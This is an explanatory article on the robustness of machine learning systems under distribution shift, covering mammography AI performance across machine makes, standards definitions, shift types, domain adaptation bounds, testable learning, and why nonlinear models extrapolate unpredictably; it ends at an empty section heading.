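# Robustness of machine learning systems under changing conditions of use, and why nonlinearity makes it hard to guarantee

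## What does it mean for a learned system to be robust?

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when circumstances change. Developers fit such a system to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and they measure its performance on further examples of the same kind. People then use it under different conditions, such as in another hospital, in worse weather, or a few years later. Researchers try to establish when the measured performance will carry over to new conditions and what to do when it won't.

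*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of robustness in breast cancer screening. The researchers ran a commercial program on 22,673 screening mammograms from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted it as flagged if it scored 23 or more, the cut-off that worked best over all the images together. Among women who had cancer, the program flagged 90.5% of those imaged on Siemens machines and 65.7% of those imaged on Philips machines. The radiologists who originally read the Philips images had caught 94.3% of the cancers, so these were not especially hard for people to find. Scores were generally lower on the Philips machines (a median of 3, against 10 for Siemens), so the cut-off was part of the problem, but lowering it to 16 for Philips alone raised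 the share of cancers flagged only to 77.1%.

The most likely cause is the training material. An executive of the manufacturer, iCAD, told the researchers that it came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, along with others such as differences in how the machines process an image. The numbers are also small (35 cancers on the Philips machines), and the study was a simulation on old images, so it left no woman undiagnosed. However, the program was licensed for all of these machines.

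Other medical imaging programs show the same pattern, to very different degrees. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* compares six studies, and in all of them performance was lower on outside data than on the developers' own. One program's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1% on outside hospital data. Another correctly cleared 94% of the patients without the condition in its developers' data, but only 70% in a group of older trauma patients.

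### Training, testing and risk

A model is a function f that turns an input x, such as a mammogram, into an output f(x), such as a score. Training adjusts the numbers inside f until its outputs agree as well as possible with the right answers y on a stock of examples, the training data. A loss function ℓ sets the penalty for each error, for instance 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the f with the smallest average loss on the n training examples:

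(1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

A low training loss is weak evidence that a model will do well on new examples, because a flexible enough model can memorize its training examples. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training as test data and measure the loss on those.

What they would like to know is the loss on cases that nobody has collected yet. For this one needs the idea of a distribution: the cases a system meets, together with how often each occurs. The risk of a model is its average loss over a whole distribution. Call the training distribution P, the distribution in use Q, and the corresponding risks R(P) and R(Q). If R(train) is the average loss on the training data, then

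R(Q) − R(train) = [ R(P) − R(train) ] + [ R(Q) − R(P) ]

The first bracket arises from having only a sample of P. The second arises from a distribution shift, meaning any difference between P and Q. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) calls the first in-distribution generalization error and the second out-of-distribution extension error, and requires a robust method to keep both small. More examples from P shrink the first bracket but do not necessarily shrink the second. The program in St. Gallen had been trained on about six million images. A test set from P does not help to measure the second bracket either, so a system can do well on a properly conducted test and then perform worse than expected in use.

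The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. Fog is rare but within the support of traffic pictures from a town with a few foggy days a year, and outside the support of pictures from a desert that never has fog. Prediction for inputs outside the support of the training distribution is called extrapolation. Without further assumptions, the training data provide no information about the right answers for these inputs.

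### Which circumstances count

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness as an AI system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The definition appears in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the first part of their 24029 series. A note adds that these circumstances include hardware failure as well as unfamiliar data.

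No useful system could meet that definition if "any" were taken literally. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) gives a short proof for one natural reading of the definition. Suppose a program sorts pictures of handwritten digits, and whenever it answers "2" to a picture, it must also answer "2" to every realistic picture that differs from it by less than some fixed amount. Suppose also that any realistic digit can be gradually changed into any other, with only realistic pictures along the way. Then a picture that the program labels "2" can be changed into a picture of a 3 in steps smaller than the fixed amount. Each picture in the sequence must get the same answer as the one before it, so the program answers "2" to the 3 as well. The same argument applies to any other realistic picture, so the program either answers "2" to all of them or never answers "2".

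The assumption about gradual changes can be disputed, but Hornischer also gives a more general theorem that doesn't need it. The proof no longer applies if the protected range can vary from picture to picture. Hornischer finds this version of robustness too weak to be very useful, and sees more promise in a probabilistic one.

In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards institute NIST adopts a different, milder ISO/IEC definition, which requires steady performance "under a variety of circumstances". This is achievable, but the definition doesn't specify which circumstances. In *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues object to such abstract definitions. They argue that a claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies which aspect of performance should hold steady ("robustness of what"), which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what"), and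 how large a drop is tolerable. This matters in practice because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but gives neither measures nor thresholds.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a December draft of the newer Part 3 of the series, gives a partial answer. It repeats the "any circumstances" definition but ties it to a domain of use, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. (Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and the final wording may differ.) In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside that range. For a speech recognizer meant for German as people speak it in Germany, these include a cheap microphone, voices in the background, or a technical term borrowed from English. Out-of-distribution robustness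 concerns conditions beyond the range, such as Austrian German, with its own words and pronunciation. Testing the recognizer on Austrian speakers tells users what to expect if they try it on such speech, but does not guarantee that it works.

The draft also counts a less obvious case as out-of-distribution: a change in the proportions of familiar inputs. Suppose the intended speakers are half men and half women, but in practice 80% are men. All these speakers belong to the domain, even though the proportions are new. "Out-of-distribution" therefore covers both unfamiliar inputs and familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions, which can call for quite different remedies.

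The domain of use may also differ from what a model has learned, because the developer declares the domain but the training data determine what the model learns. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic sign detector for European cars. Failure on a Chinese sign would be unsurprising, because such signs are outside the detector's domain. But the detector may also fail on a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, if the training data include only a few pictures of it. The Philips machines in St. Gallen seem to resemble the rare European sign, since the licence covered them but the training data apparently included few examples from them. The screening programme could hardly have known this, because the manufacturer had published no detailed account of the data.

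Nobody intends these changes to make the system fail, whereas research on adversarial robustness studies changes that somebody chooses in order to cause an error, such as a small sticker that makes a program read a stop sign as a speed limit. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) makes the usual distinction between such attacks and natural or non-malicious changes such as sensor noise, image compression, weather and drift over time. An attacker looks for the worst loss among all inputs within a small distance of x, while the effect of a natural shift is measured by the average loss over Q. A model that withstands every change up to a given size also withstands natural changes of that size. But nightfall or a different X-ray detector can alter an image far more than the tiny perturbations used in most attacks. Which problem matters depends on the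 use. Tamponi and colleagues point out that attacks are a serious concern for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.

### How distributions shift

Researchers sort natural shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. One can write the probability of meeting input x with right answer y in two ways, where the bar means "given":

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)  
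P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Under covariate shift, the frequency of different inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. The pictures are darker, but the model should still label pedestrians as pedestrians.

Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. The University of Pennsylvania's *Distribution shift*, a set of lecture notes, connects this with tasks in which the model infers causes from effects, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. For example, more people in a waiting room have influenza in January than in July, but the symptoms of influenza are the same in both months. Label shift can worsen some measures of performance while leaving others unchanged. A program that flags 90% of ill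 patients and clears 90% of healthy ones is 90% accurate however many patients are ill. If one patient in ten is ill, then among 1,000 patients it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so an alarm has a 50% chance of being correct. If one in a hundred is ill, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and that chance falls to about 8%.

Concept shift changes P(y | x), the relation between the input and the right answer. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States. "A coke" can mean a cola in one place and any fizzy drink in another. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness also shift over time. Such changes can be undetectable from the inputs alone. If all the right answers to a yes-or-no task reversed overnight, a model that had been right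 95% of the time would be right 5% of the time, even though the inputs would look the same as before.

A system's performance can also move when every case is of a familiar kind. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on group A and 80% accurate on group B, and let a be the share of cases that come from group A. Then

accuracy = 0.95 · a + 0.80 · (1 − a)

An even mix of A and B gives 87.5% accuracy. A mix of 20% A and 80% B gives 83%, even though the model does as well on each group as before. As long as the two group figures hold, no mix can bring the accuracy below 80%, the figure for the worse group. The worst group's accuracy is therefore a more cautious figure to quote than the average. In St. Gallen, the program caught 83.8% of cancers across all three makes of machine, but that figure depended on how many women were screened on each make. A region with only Philips machines could have expected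 a figure closer to 65.7%.

### Robustness and accuracy

Accuracy is a level of performance, and robustness is the steadiness of that level. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, accepts the odd consequence that a model which does badly everywhere can count as robust. A coin toss is right half the time on any yes-or-no question with any distribution. (The same survey treats robustness as evidence that a model has a deeper grasp of its task, which is hard to square with the coin.)

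When someone has to choose between systems, it seems sensible to report both how well each one performs and how much its performance drops when conditions change. Under one method in the ISO/IEC draft, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold fixed beforehand. With a threshold of five percentage points, a model that goes from 75% to 74% passes and one that goes from 95% to 85% fails, although the second is better under both conditions. NIST likewise defines accuracy and robustness separately and warns that the two can be in tension.

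Whether a system appears robust also depends on which measure of performance one watches. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 British women, most of them from 2015 and 2016. It found more cancers than the first human reader and recalled more women for further examination, 6.5% against 5.5%. In late 2023 the researchers ran it at two London screening services, without using its results in patients' care, and with cut-offs set on the old data. It would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the human first readers. After about two weeks they raised the cut-offs, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

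By one common measure, the system was robust. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case with cancer higher than a randomly chosen case without it, was 0.98 on both the old and the new data. The system still ranked the images equally well, but with a fixed cut-off it now raised far too many false alarms. Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to several changes over the eight years, including newer machines and a different mix of cases, so covariate shift and label shift probably occurred together. The human readers also recalled fewer healthy women than before, which widened the gap between them and the system.

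### Linear and nonlinear models

The 2021 ISO/IEC report describes neural networks as especially difficult because they are hard to explain and "sometimes have unexpected behaviour due to their non-linear nature".

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For d features,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b  
f(x) = w · x + b, for short

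In a linear model, increasing a feature by one unit always changes the output by the same amount, whatever the other features are and however far the input is from the training data. A nonlinear model is any model without this property.

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum. In a ReLU network that function returns the larger of zero and the sum. With a single layer of units h,

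h = max(0, W x + b)  
f(x) = v · h + c

where W and v hold the weights and b and c the constants. As long as the same units stay above zero, the network behaves exactly like a linear model. When an input moves far enough to switch a unit on or off, the slope can change, so the network as a whole is linear in pieces.

A toy network with one unit, f(x) = 10 · max(0, x − 1), is enough to show the trouble. Every test with an input between 0 and 1 gives an output of 0. At 2 the output is 10. A linear model that gives 0 all the way from 0 to 1 gives 0 everywhere, so those tests would have revealed its behaviour at 2 as well. (Whether 0 is the right answer at 2 is a separate matter.)

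The Lipschitz constant L puts a number on how abruptly a function can change. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change that the function allows. With ‖ ‖ for length,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖, for every pair of inputs x and x′  
L = ‖w‖, if f is linear

For the toy network, the Lipschitz constant L is 10, so if an input moves by 0.1, the output moves by at most 1, whichever piece the input is on. A small constant limits how much a disturbance can change the output, but it does not make the output correct. For example, a program that gave every mammogram the same score would have a Lipschitz constant of 0.

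## What can be guaranteed about performance on data unlike the training data?

A guarantee about new conditions concerns the distribution in use, Q, but the training data come from a different distribution, P. How strong the guarantee can be depends on how P relates to Q. The limits below apply to every learning method, linear or nonlinear.

### Inputs that never occur in training

Suppose a set of inputs, A, never occurs under the training distribution P but makes up a share Q(A) of the cases in use. For example, if a system learns from traffic pictures taken in a desert and then has to work in a foggy town, A is the set of pictures with fog. Suppose also that the system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a pedestrian on the road. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that no learning method can guarantee good answers in this situation.

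Imagine two tasks. For inputs outside A, the right answers are the same in both. For inputs inside A they are opposite, so that whenever the right answer is "yes" in one task, it is "no" in the other. No training example comes from A, so both tasks produce the same training data, and a learning method will produce the same model for both. On each input in A, that model is right in one task and wrong in the other. If e₁ and e₂ are its error rates in use on the two tasks, then

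e₁ + e₂ ≥ Q(A)  
so the larger of e₁ and e₂ is at least Q(A) / 2

If 30% of the pictures are foggy, the model gets at least 15% of all pictures wrong in one of the two tasks, even if it is perfect in clear weather. A model that is perfect in clear weather and guesses at random between the two answers for each foggy picture gets 15% wrong on average in both tasks, so 15% is the lowest average error rate that any method can guarantee across the two tasks.

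More pictures from the desert do not help, and neither do unlabelled pictures from the town, since the pictures are the same in both tasks and only the correct answers differ. A trained network will still produce an answer for every foggy picture, right or wrong. A ReLU network, for example, extrapolates linearly far from its training data.

Fog does not turn pedestrians into empty road, so the second task is arguably absurd, and there is good reason to expect better than the worst case. But this reason depends on knowledge about fog, which somebody has to add to the argument as an assumption. Zhao also concludes that no algorithm withstands every shift, and that theory can only help people state, test and exploit assumptions about the shift they expect.

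Good performance is not guaranteed even on familiar inputs if their correct answers can change. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, conclude that adapting to such a change, called concept shift, is impossible without labelled data from the new setting, because learning how answers depend on inputs requires observing both together.

### Familiar inputs in new proportions

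The outlook is better under covariate shift, as long as every input that occurs in use could also have occurred in training. Write R_P(h) and R_Q(h) for the risk of a model h under P and under Q. If no input is more than c times as frequent in use as in training, each error weighs at most c times as much as before, so

R_Q(h) ≤ c · R_P(h)

A model with an error rate of 5% under P then has at most 10% under Q if c is 2. If c is 20, the limit is 100%, which is no guarantee at all. (Reweighting, a training method, relies on the same ratio of frequencies.)

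Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the training and new distributions relate, the number of examples needed to learn a good model grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also show that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the new distribution, which are usually much cheaper.

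### The Ben-David bound

The best-known general guarantee comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). It allows the inputs and the answers to change at the same time, and it depends on the class of models, H, that the developer is choosing from, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. The task is again a yes-or-no question, and risk is the error rate.

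Two quantities describe the shift. To define the divergence, let D_P(h, h′) be the share of inputs under P on which two models h and h′ give different answers, and D_Q(h, h′) the same share under Q. Then

½ d(P, Q) = the largest |D_P(h, h′) − D_Q(h, h′)| for any h and h′ in H

This half-divergence lies between 0 and 1. It is large if some pair of models agrees on nearly all the old inputs and disagrees on many of the new ones, or the other way round.

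The joint error λ measures whether a single model could do well in both settings:

λ = the smallest R_P(h) + R_Q(h) for any h in H

Let h\* be the model with this smallest sum. Now take any model h in the class, for example the one that training produced. Whenever h gives a wrong answer, either h\* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h\*) + D_Q(h, h\*)

By the definition of the divergence, the two models cannot disagree much more often under Q than under P:

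D_Q(h, h\*) ≤ D_P(h, h\*) + ½ d(P, Q)

And if two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong:

D_P(h, h\*) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h\*)

Putting these together, the two error rates of h\* add up to λ, and the result is

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.05 under P, and the joint error is 0.02. If the half-divergence is 0.10, the model's error rate under Q is at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17. If the half-divergence is 0.90, the bound is 0.97, which is useless because a coin toss is wrong only half the time. A bound this high gives no assurance, but the model might still do very well under Q.

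If the joint error λ is high, no model in the class can have a low error rate under both P and Q. Because λ is the smallest sum of the two error rates for any model in the class, every model satisfies R_Q(h) ≥ λ − R_P(h). If λ is 0.40, a model with an error rate of 0.05 under P must have an error rate of at least 0.35 under Q. Kouw and Loog say that if the joint error is too large, a model trained in the old setting can never be approximately correct in the new one.

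### What can be estimated without new labels

The error rate under P is easy to estimate from an ordinary test set. Estimating the divergence requires inputs from both settings but no answers. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that mixes old and new inputs and looks for the classifier that best tells them apart, considering only classifiers that mark the inputs on which some pair of models in H disagrees. The estimated half-divergence is 1 minus the sum of that classifier's error rates on the old and new inputs. If it misplaces 45% of each, the estimate is 0.10. If it misplaces 5% of each, the estimate is 0.90.

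This also shows how crude the measure is. If the models in the class can recognize the make of an X-ray machine from its images, the half-divergence between two makes will be close to 1, whether or not the visible difference is related to cancer.

Finding the best classifier is also hard. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) write in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that all known algorithms for computing the divergence take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. In practice one can train a classifier and hope it is nearly the best, but if it isn't, the estimated divergence is too low and the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

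The joint error λ depends on the right answers in the new setting, so without labels from that setting, its value has to be assumed. If all the right answers reverse, as in the earlier example of concept shift, the divergence is 0 and the model looks safe by every available measurement. Every model is then right on each input either before or after the reversal but never both, so λ equals 1 and the bound still holds. Most of the other bounds that Redko and colleagues collect also contain a term that one can't estimate.

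### What a richer class of models does to the bound

When a developer adds models to the class, the divergence stays the same or grows because it is a maximum over pairs of models, and the joint error stays the same or shrinks because it is a minimum over models.

The effect on the divergence can be large. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, spread evenly under P. Under Q, they are spread evenly over the numbers whose first decimal digit is even, so 0.27 can occur and 0.31 cannot. A linear classifier with one feature answers "yes" on one side of a threshold and "no" on the other. Two such classifiers disagree on the interval between their thresholds. The largest difference between an interval's probability under P and its probability under Q is 0.10, so the half-divergence is 0.10.

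A nonlinear model that can switch between "yes" and "no" nine times can answer "yes" for exactly the numbers with an even first digit. It disagrees with a model that always answers "no" on half the inputs under P and on all of them under Q, so the half-divergence for this richer class is 0.50. Suppose the right answers follow a threshold and stay the same, so that λ is 0 for both classes. For a model with an error rate of 0.05 under P, the bound is 0.15 with the linear class and 0.55 with the nonlinear one. The distributions are the same in both cases. (No input is more than twice as frequent under Q as under P, so the simpler bound for covariate shift gives 0.10 for either class. It is the better one here, but it requires the right answers to stay fixed.)

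Redko and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two overlapping clouds of data points. A linear classifier could not tell the clouds apart, while a nonlinear one did so fairly well, so the measured divergence was much larger for nonlinear classifiers.

Richer classes also need more data. The full version of the bound contains a correction for estimating the divergence from m old and m new inputs:

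4 · √( (2V · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

Here δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and V is the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible combination of answers. For linear classifiers with two features, V is 3, and the correction is 0.32 with 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, reducing the correction to 0.10 takes roughly 80 billion inputs of each kind. These figures are for the worst case, and the estimate is often more accurate, but the bound cannot give a useful guarantee for a large network with an ordinary amount of data.

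Simple models are not always safer. If no linear model is accurate in both settings, λ is large for the linear class, which raises the lower limit on R_Q(h).

### Learning with the option to refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan avoid computing the divergence. In the framework they call testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It then either refuses the new inputs altogether or accepts them and outputs a model. Two conditions apply, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

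- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, the error rate of its model under Q is at most ε, a small number chosen beforehand.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, the algorithm accepts.

Soundness alone is not useful, because an algorithm that always refuses is never wrong. An algorithm can also achieve completeness alone simply by always accepting.

Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin show how this can work. Suppose one such classifier gives the right answer for every input, old or new. The training data then fix the direction of the boundary to within a small angle, so the remaining possible classifiers agree everywhere except in a thin wedge around the estimated boundary. The algorithm counts the new inputs that fall in the wedge. If only 1% do, the error rate can't be much more than 1%, however far the other inputs are from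 the training data. If many do, the algorithm refuses.

This is consistent with the impossibility argument. Two tasks that agree on all the training data and give opposite answers everywhere else cannot both have a single straight boundary of this kind, so the assumption about the class excludes at least one of them. If that assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds.

For other classes, the algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of features. If the low-order moments of the new inputs differ noticeably from those of the training inputs, it makes no predictions. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and predicts using the polynomial's sign.

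If no model in the class is correct in both settings, the soundness guarantee must allow an error rate of a constant times λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm in this framework can avoid an error proportional to λ. The option to refuse therefore protects against harmful changes in the inputs but does not detect concept shift.

For some classes, any algorithm of this kind is also much slower than ordinary learning without a shift. Its running time grows like 2^d, where d is the number of features, compared with roughly 2^√d for ordinary learning. With 100 features, ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is about 10³⁰ steps instead of about a thousand.

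Another weakness is that completeness doesn't require an algorithm to accept if the input distribution has changed at all, so it may refuse after a tiny, harmless shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) also requires the algorithm to accept whenever the total variation distance between the training and test input distributions is below a fixed tolerance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

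### Guarantees for neural networks

These early results covered classifiers such as linear ones and decision trees. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks, with numbers as outputs instead of yes or no. The loss L is the square root of the average squared error. If the algorithm accepts, then with high probability its model h satisfies

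L_Q(h) ≤ opt + λ + ε

where opt is the smallest loss that any network in the class achieves under P, and λ is again the smallest sum of losses under P and Q. If opt is 0.10, λ is 0.25 and ε is 0.05, the loss in use is at most 0.40.

The proof makes no assumption about the inputs under Q, but it restricts the training inputs. In one version, they must lie within a fixed distance of the origin and be hypercontractive, which roughly means that no polynomial of the features takes values far above its typical size too often. In the other, they can be unbounded, but extreme values must become rare faster than exponentially. Both versions require the right answers to be bounded, and the researchers show that some such limit is unavoidable.

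The algorithm for bounded inputs first refuses if any new input lies outside the permitted distance. It then describes each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs from both distributions, and fits a weighted sum of these similarities to the training answers. Another weighted sum, which is unknown, comes close to the network that is best for both settings. The fitted sum is close to the unknown one on the training inputs, but the algorithm must ensure that they stay close on the new inputs. It therefore uses a standard matrix calculation to check all possible weighted sums at once, and refuses if any has a noticeably larger average square on the new inputs than on the training inputs.

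The running time depends strongly on the type of network. In the table, d is the number of input features, M the limit on the answers, k the number of units in the first layer, and t the number of layers, including the output layer. A sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function that some networks use in place of the ReLU. The times apply to networks with bounded weights.

| Class of networks | Running time for bounded training inputs |
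|---|---|
| Sigmoid network with one hidden layer | polynomial in d, M and 1/ε |
| Single ReLU unit | polynomial in d and M, times 2^O(1/ε) |
| Sigmoid network with t layers | polynomial in d and M, times 2^O((log 1/ε)^(t−1)) |
| Network of units with Lipschitz constant 1 | polynomial in d and M, times 2^Õ(k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε) |

O and Õ leave out constant factors, and Õ also leaves out logarithms. The last row includes ReLU networks. With 100 units in the first layer, three layers and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 40,000 before including the omitted factors, so no computer could run the algorithm. For unbounded inputs the running times are generally worse, with d raised to a power that grows with k.

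Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that for bounded inputs, their running times match the best known ones for ordinary learning with a proof of success, so the distribution shift is not what makes the algorithm slow. Practical training is much faster because it comes without such a proof. The guarantee also applies only to the model that the algorithm produces, so it can't certify a network already trained in the usual way, such as a commercial mammography program.

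*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist without the assumptions about the training inputs, even for linear classifiers. Such an algorithm would also solve the long-standing open problem of efficiently learning rules that apply when every condition on at least one of several lists is met. The proof shows how to efficiently turn an algorithm that refuses whole sets of inputs into one that refuses single inputs, which researchers already knew to be at least as hard as the open problem. For linear classifiers, an efficient algorithm does exist if it can request the right answers for inputs of its own choosing before it sees the new data.

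## Why does nonlinearity make behaviour under new conditions harder to predict?

The impossibility argument about foggy pictures applies to both linear and nonlinear methods. Nonlinearity adds a separate difficulty, because we can infer less from a limited number of examples or measurements about what happens elsewhere. This applies both to the rule a system has to learn and to the trained model, whose behaviour people want to predict before they use it under new conditions.

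### Many functions fit the same data

A linear model with one feature has two adjustable numbers, a slope and a constant, so two exact examples determine its output everywhere. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained 100 small ReLU networks, each from a different random start, on a task with only two inputs, x = 0 and x = 1, whose correct outputs were 0 and 1. All the networks learned both answers, but each behaved differently between 0 and 1, where there were no training examples. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs spread the examples out around 0 and 1 and made the networks much more predictable between them.

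Even a dense set of examples leaves the function open outside their range. Compare sin(x) with its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a standard approximation to the sine near 0:

T(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

| x | sin(x) | T(x) |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| π | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| 3π/2 | −1.000 | −0.444 |
| 2π | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 |

Between −π and π, the two functions differ by at most about 0.007, so someone with slightly noisy examples from that range could hardly tell which function produced them.

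Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, use this pair and prove a limit on how well anyone could tell. Suppose there are n examples, each with random (normally distributed) noise of standard deviation σ, and let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the two functions over the training range. Any method of choosing between them then has, for at least one of the two functions,

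probability of choosing correctly ≤ Φ( √n · ε / 2σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples spread evenly from −π to π, the limit is 59%, which is little better than a coin toss. Reaching 95% takes about 51,000 examples. A single example at 2π with the same noise would settle the matter.

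The researchers also trained several models on noiseless sine values and tested them between π and 3π. One was an ordinary neural network with five hidden layers. TabPFN and TimesFM are large models that other groups had already trained, TabPFN for tables and TimesFM for time series. SINDy fits a short formula, which here is a polynomial if the only input is x. Each model's input was either x or the pair sin x and cos x. The error in the table is the average absolute error divided by the average absolute value of the correct answer, so a model that always output 0 would have an error of 100%.

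| Model | Error with x as input | Error with sin x and cos x as inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| SINDy | far above 9,999% | 0.0% |

Within the training range, the neural network's error was about 0.3% with either kind of input, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference. The sine and cosine help because they repeat, so the inputs for x = 7 are the same as those for x = 7 − 2π. That value lies inside the training range, so the models no longer have to extrapolate.

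This only works if the true function also repeats. The same predictions are off by 99.8% when measured against the polynomial. TimesFM did fairly well even with x alone, apparently because its earlier training biased it towards repeating patterns. When given values of the polynomial instead, it still continued them roughly as a sine wave.

A developer can try to choose between such assumptions by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. In 300 trials with sine data, cross-validation chose the sine and cosine inputs 81.3% of the time and polynomial inputs otherwise. Aguilar and colleagues then held out a strip of data just beyond the training range and chose the inputs that did best there. This gave the right choice every time, but it requires data from beyond the training range.

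### Effects do not add

New conditions often come in combinations, such as darkness with rain and a dirty lens. Suppose ten conditions can each be on (1) or off (0), and the output of a model depends on them linearly:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

Suppose a linear model takes ten on/off conditions as inputs, and its output is a constant b plus the weight of each condition that is on. Measuring the output with every condition off gives b. Ten more measurements, each with only one condition on, give the ten weights once b is subtracted. These 11 measurements determine the output for the other 1,013 combinations of conditions.

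If the conditions can interact in any way, each of the 1,024 combinations can have its own output, so the tester has to measure them all. If each measurement takes 1,000 pictures, that is over a million pictures instead of 11,000. In one intermediate case, conditions interact only in pairs. This adds 45 pair effects to the 11 numbers above, so 56 measurements are enough, but the tester needs some reason to believe that larger groups don't interact.

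A single ReLU unit can make two harmless changes fail together. Suppose a program outputs a correction to a car's steering, in degrees, and the right correction is 0 in all of the following cases. Let x₁ be 1 in the dark and x₂ be 1 in rain, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = 10 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is 0 on a dry day, a dry night or a rainy day, but 10 on a rainy night. A tester who tries darkness and rain only separately finds nothing wrong.

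A linear model can fail in a similar way if people apply a cut-off to its output. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian whenever a linear score reaches 50. A pedestrian scores 70 on a dry day, and darkness and rain each lower the score by 12. The detector finds the pedestrian in the dark (58) and in the rain (58), but misses the same person on a rainy night (46). Testers could predict this failure from the scores in the separate tests, since 70 − 12 − 12 = 46. The steering program's failure can't be predicted this way because its separate outputs are all 0.

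### Local sensitivity does not carry over

One way to examine a model is to change an input slightly and measure how much the output changes. For a linear model, one such test per feature is enough, because each feature's slope is the same everywhere.

A nonlinear model's slope may be very different at different inputs. At π, the sine has a slope of −1 and its Taylor polynomial has a slope of −0.98. At 2π, the sine's slope is 1 and the polynomial's is 21. Measuring both slopes at π would give no reason to expect the polynomial to be 21 times as sensitive as the sine at 2π.

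How far a measured slope is useful depends on how quickly the slope itself can change. If it changes by at most M per unit of distance, a straight-line prediction over a distance s has an error of at most

M · s² / 2

For the sine function, M, the bound on the size of the second derivative, is 1. The error of a linear approximation is therefore at most 0.005 over a distance of 0.1, but over a distance of 2 the bound is 2, which is useless for a function that only ranges from −1 to 1. A ReLU network has no such M because its slope jumps whenever a unit switches on or off.

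The Lipschitz constant limits the slope everywhere, but finding its exact value for a large network takes a great deal of computation, and testing slopes at a sample of inputs only shows that the constant is at least as large as the steepest slope in the sample. Local tests are even less informative when a system's outputs affect its later inputs, because a small change can then lead to inputs that nobody tested.

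### How ReLU networks extrapolate

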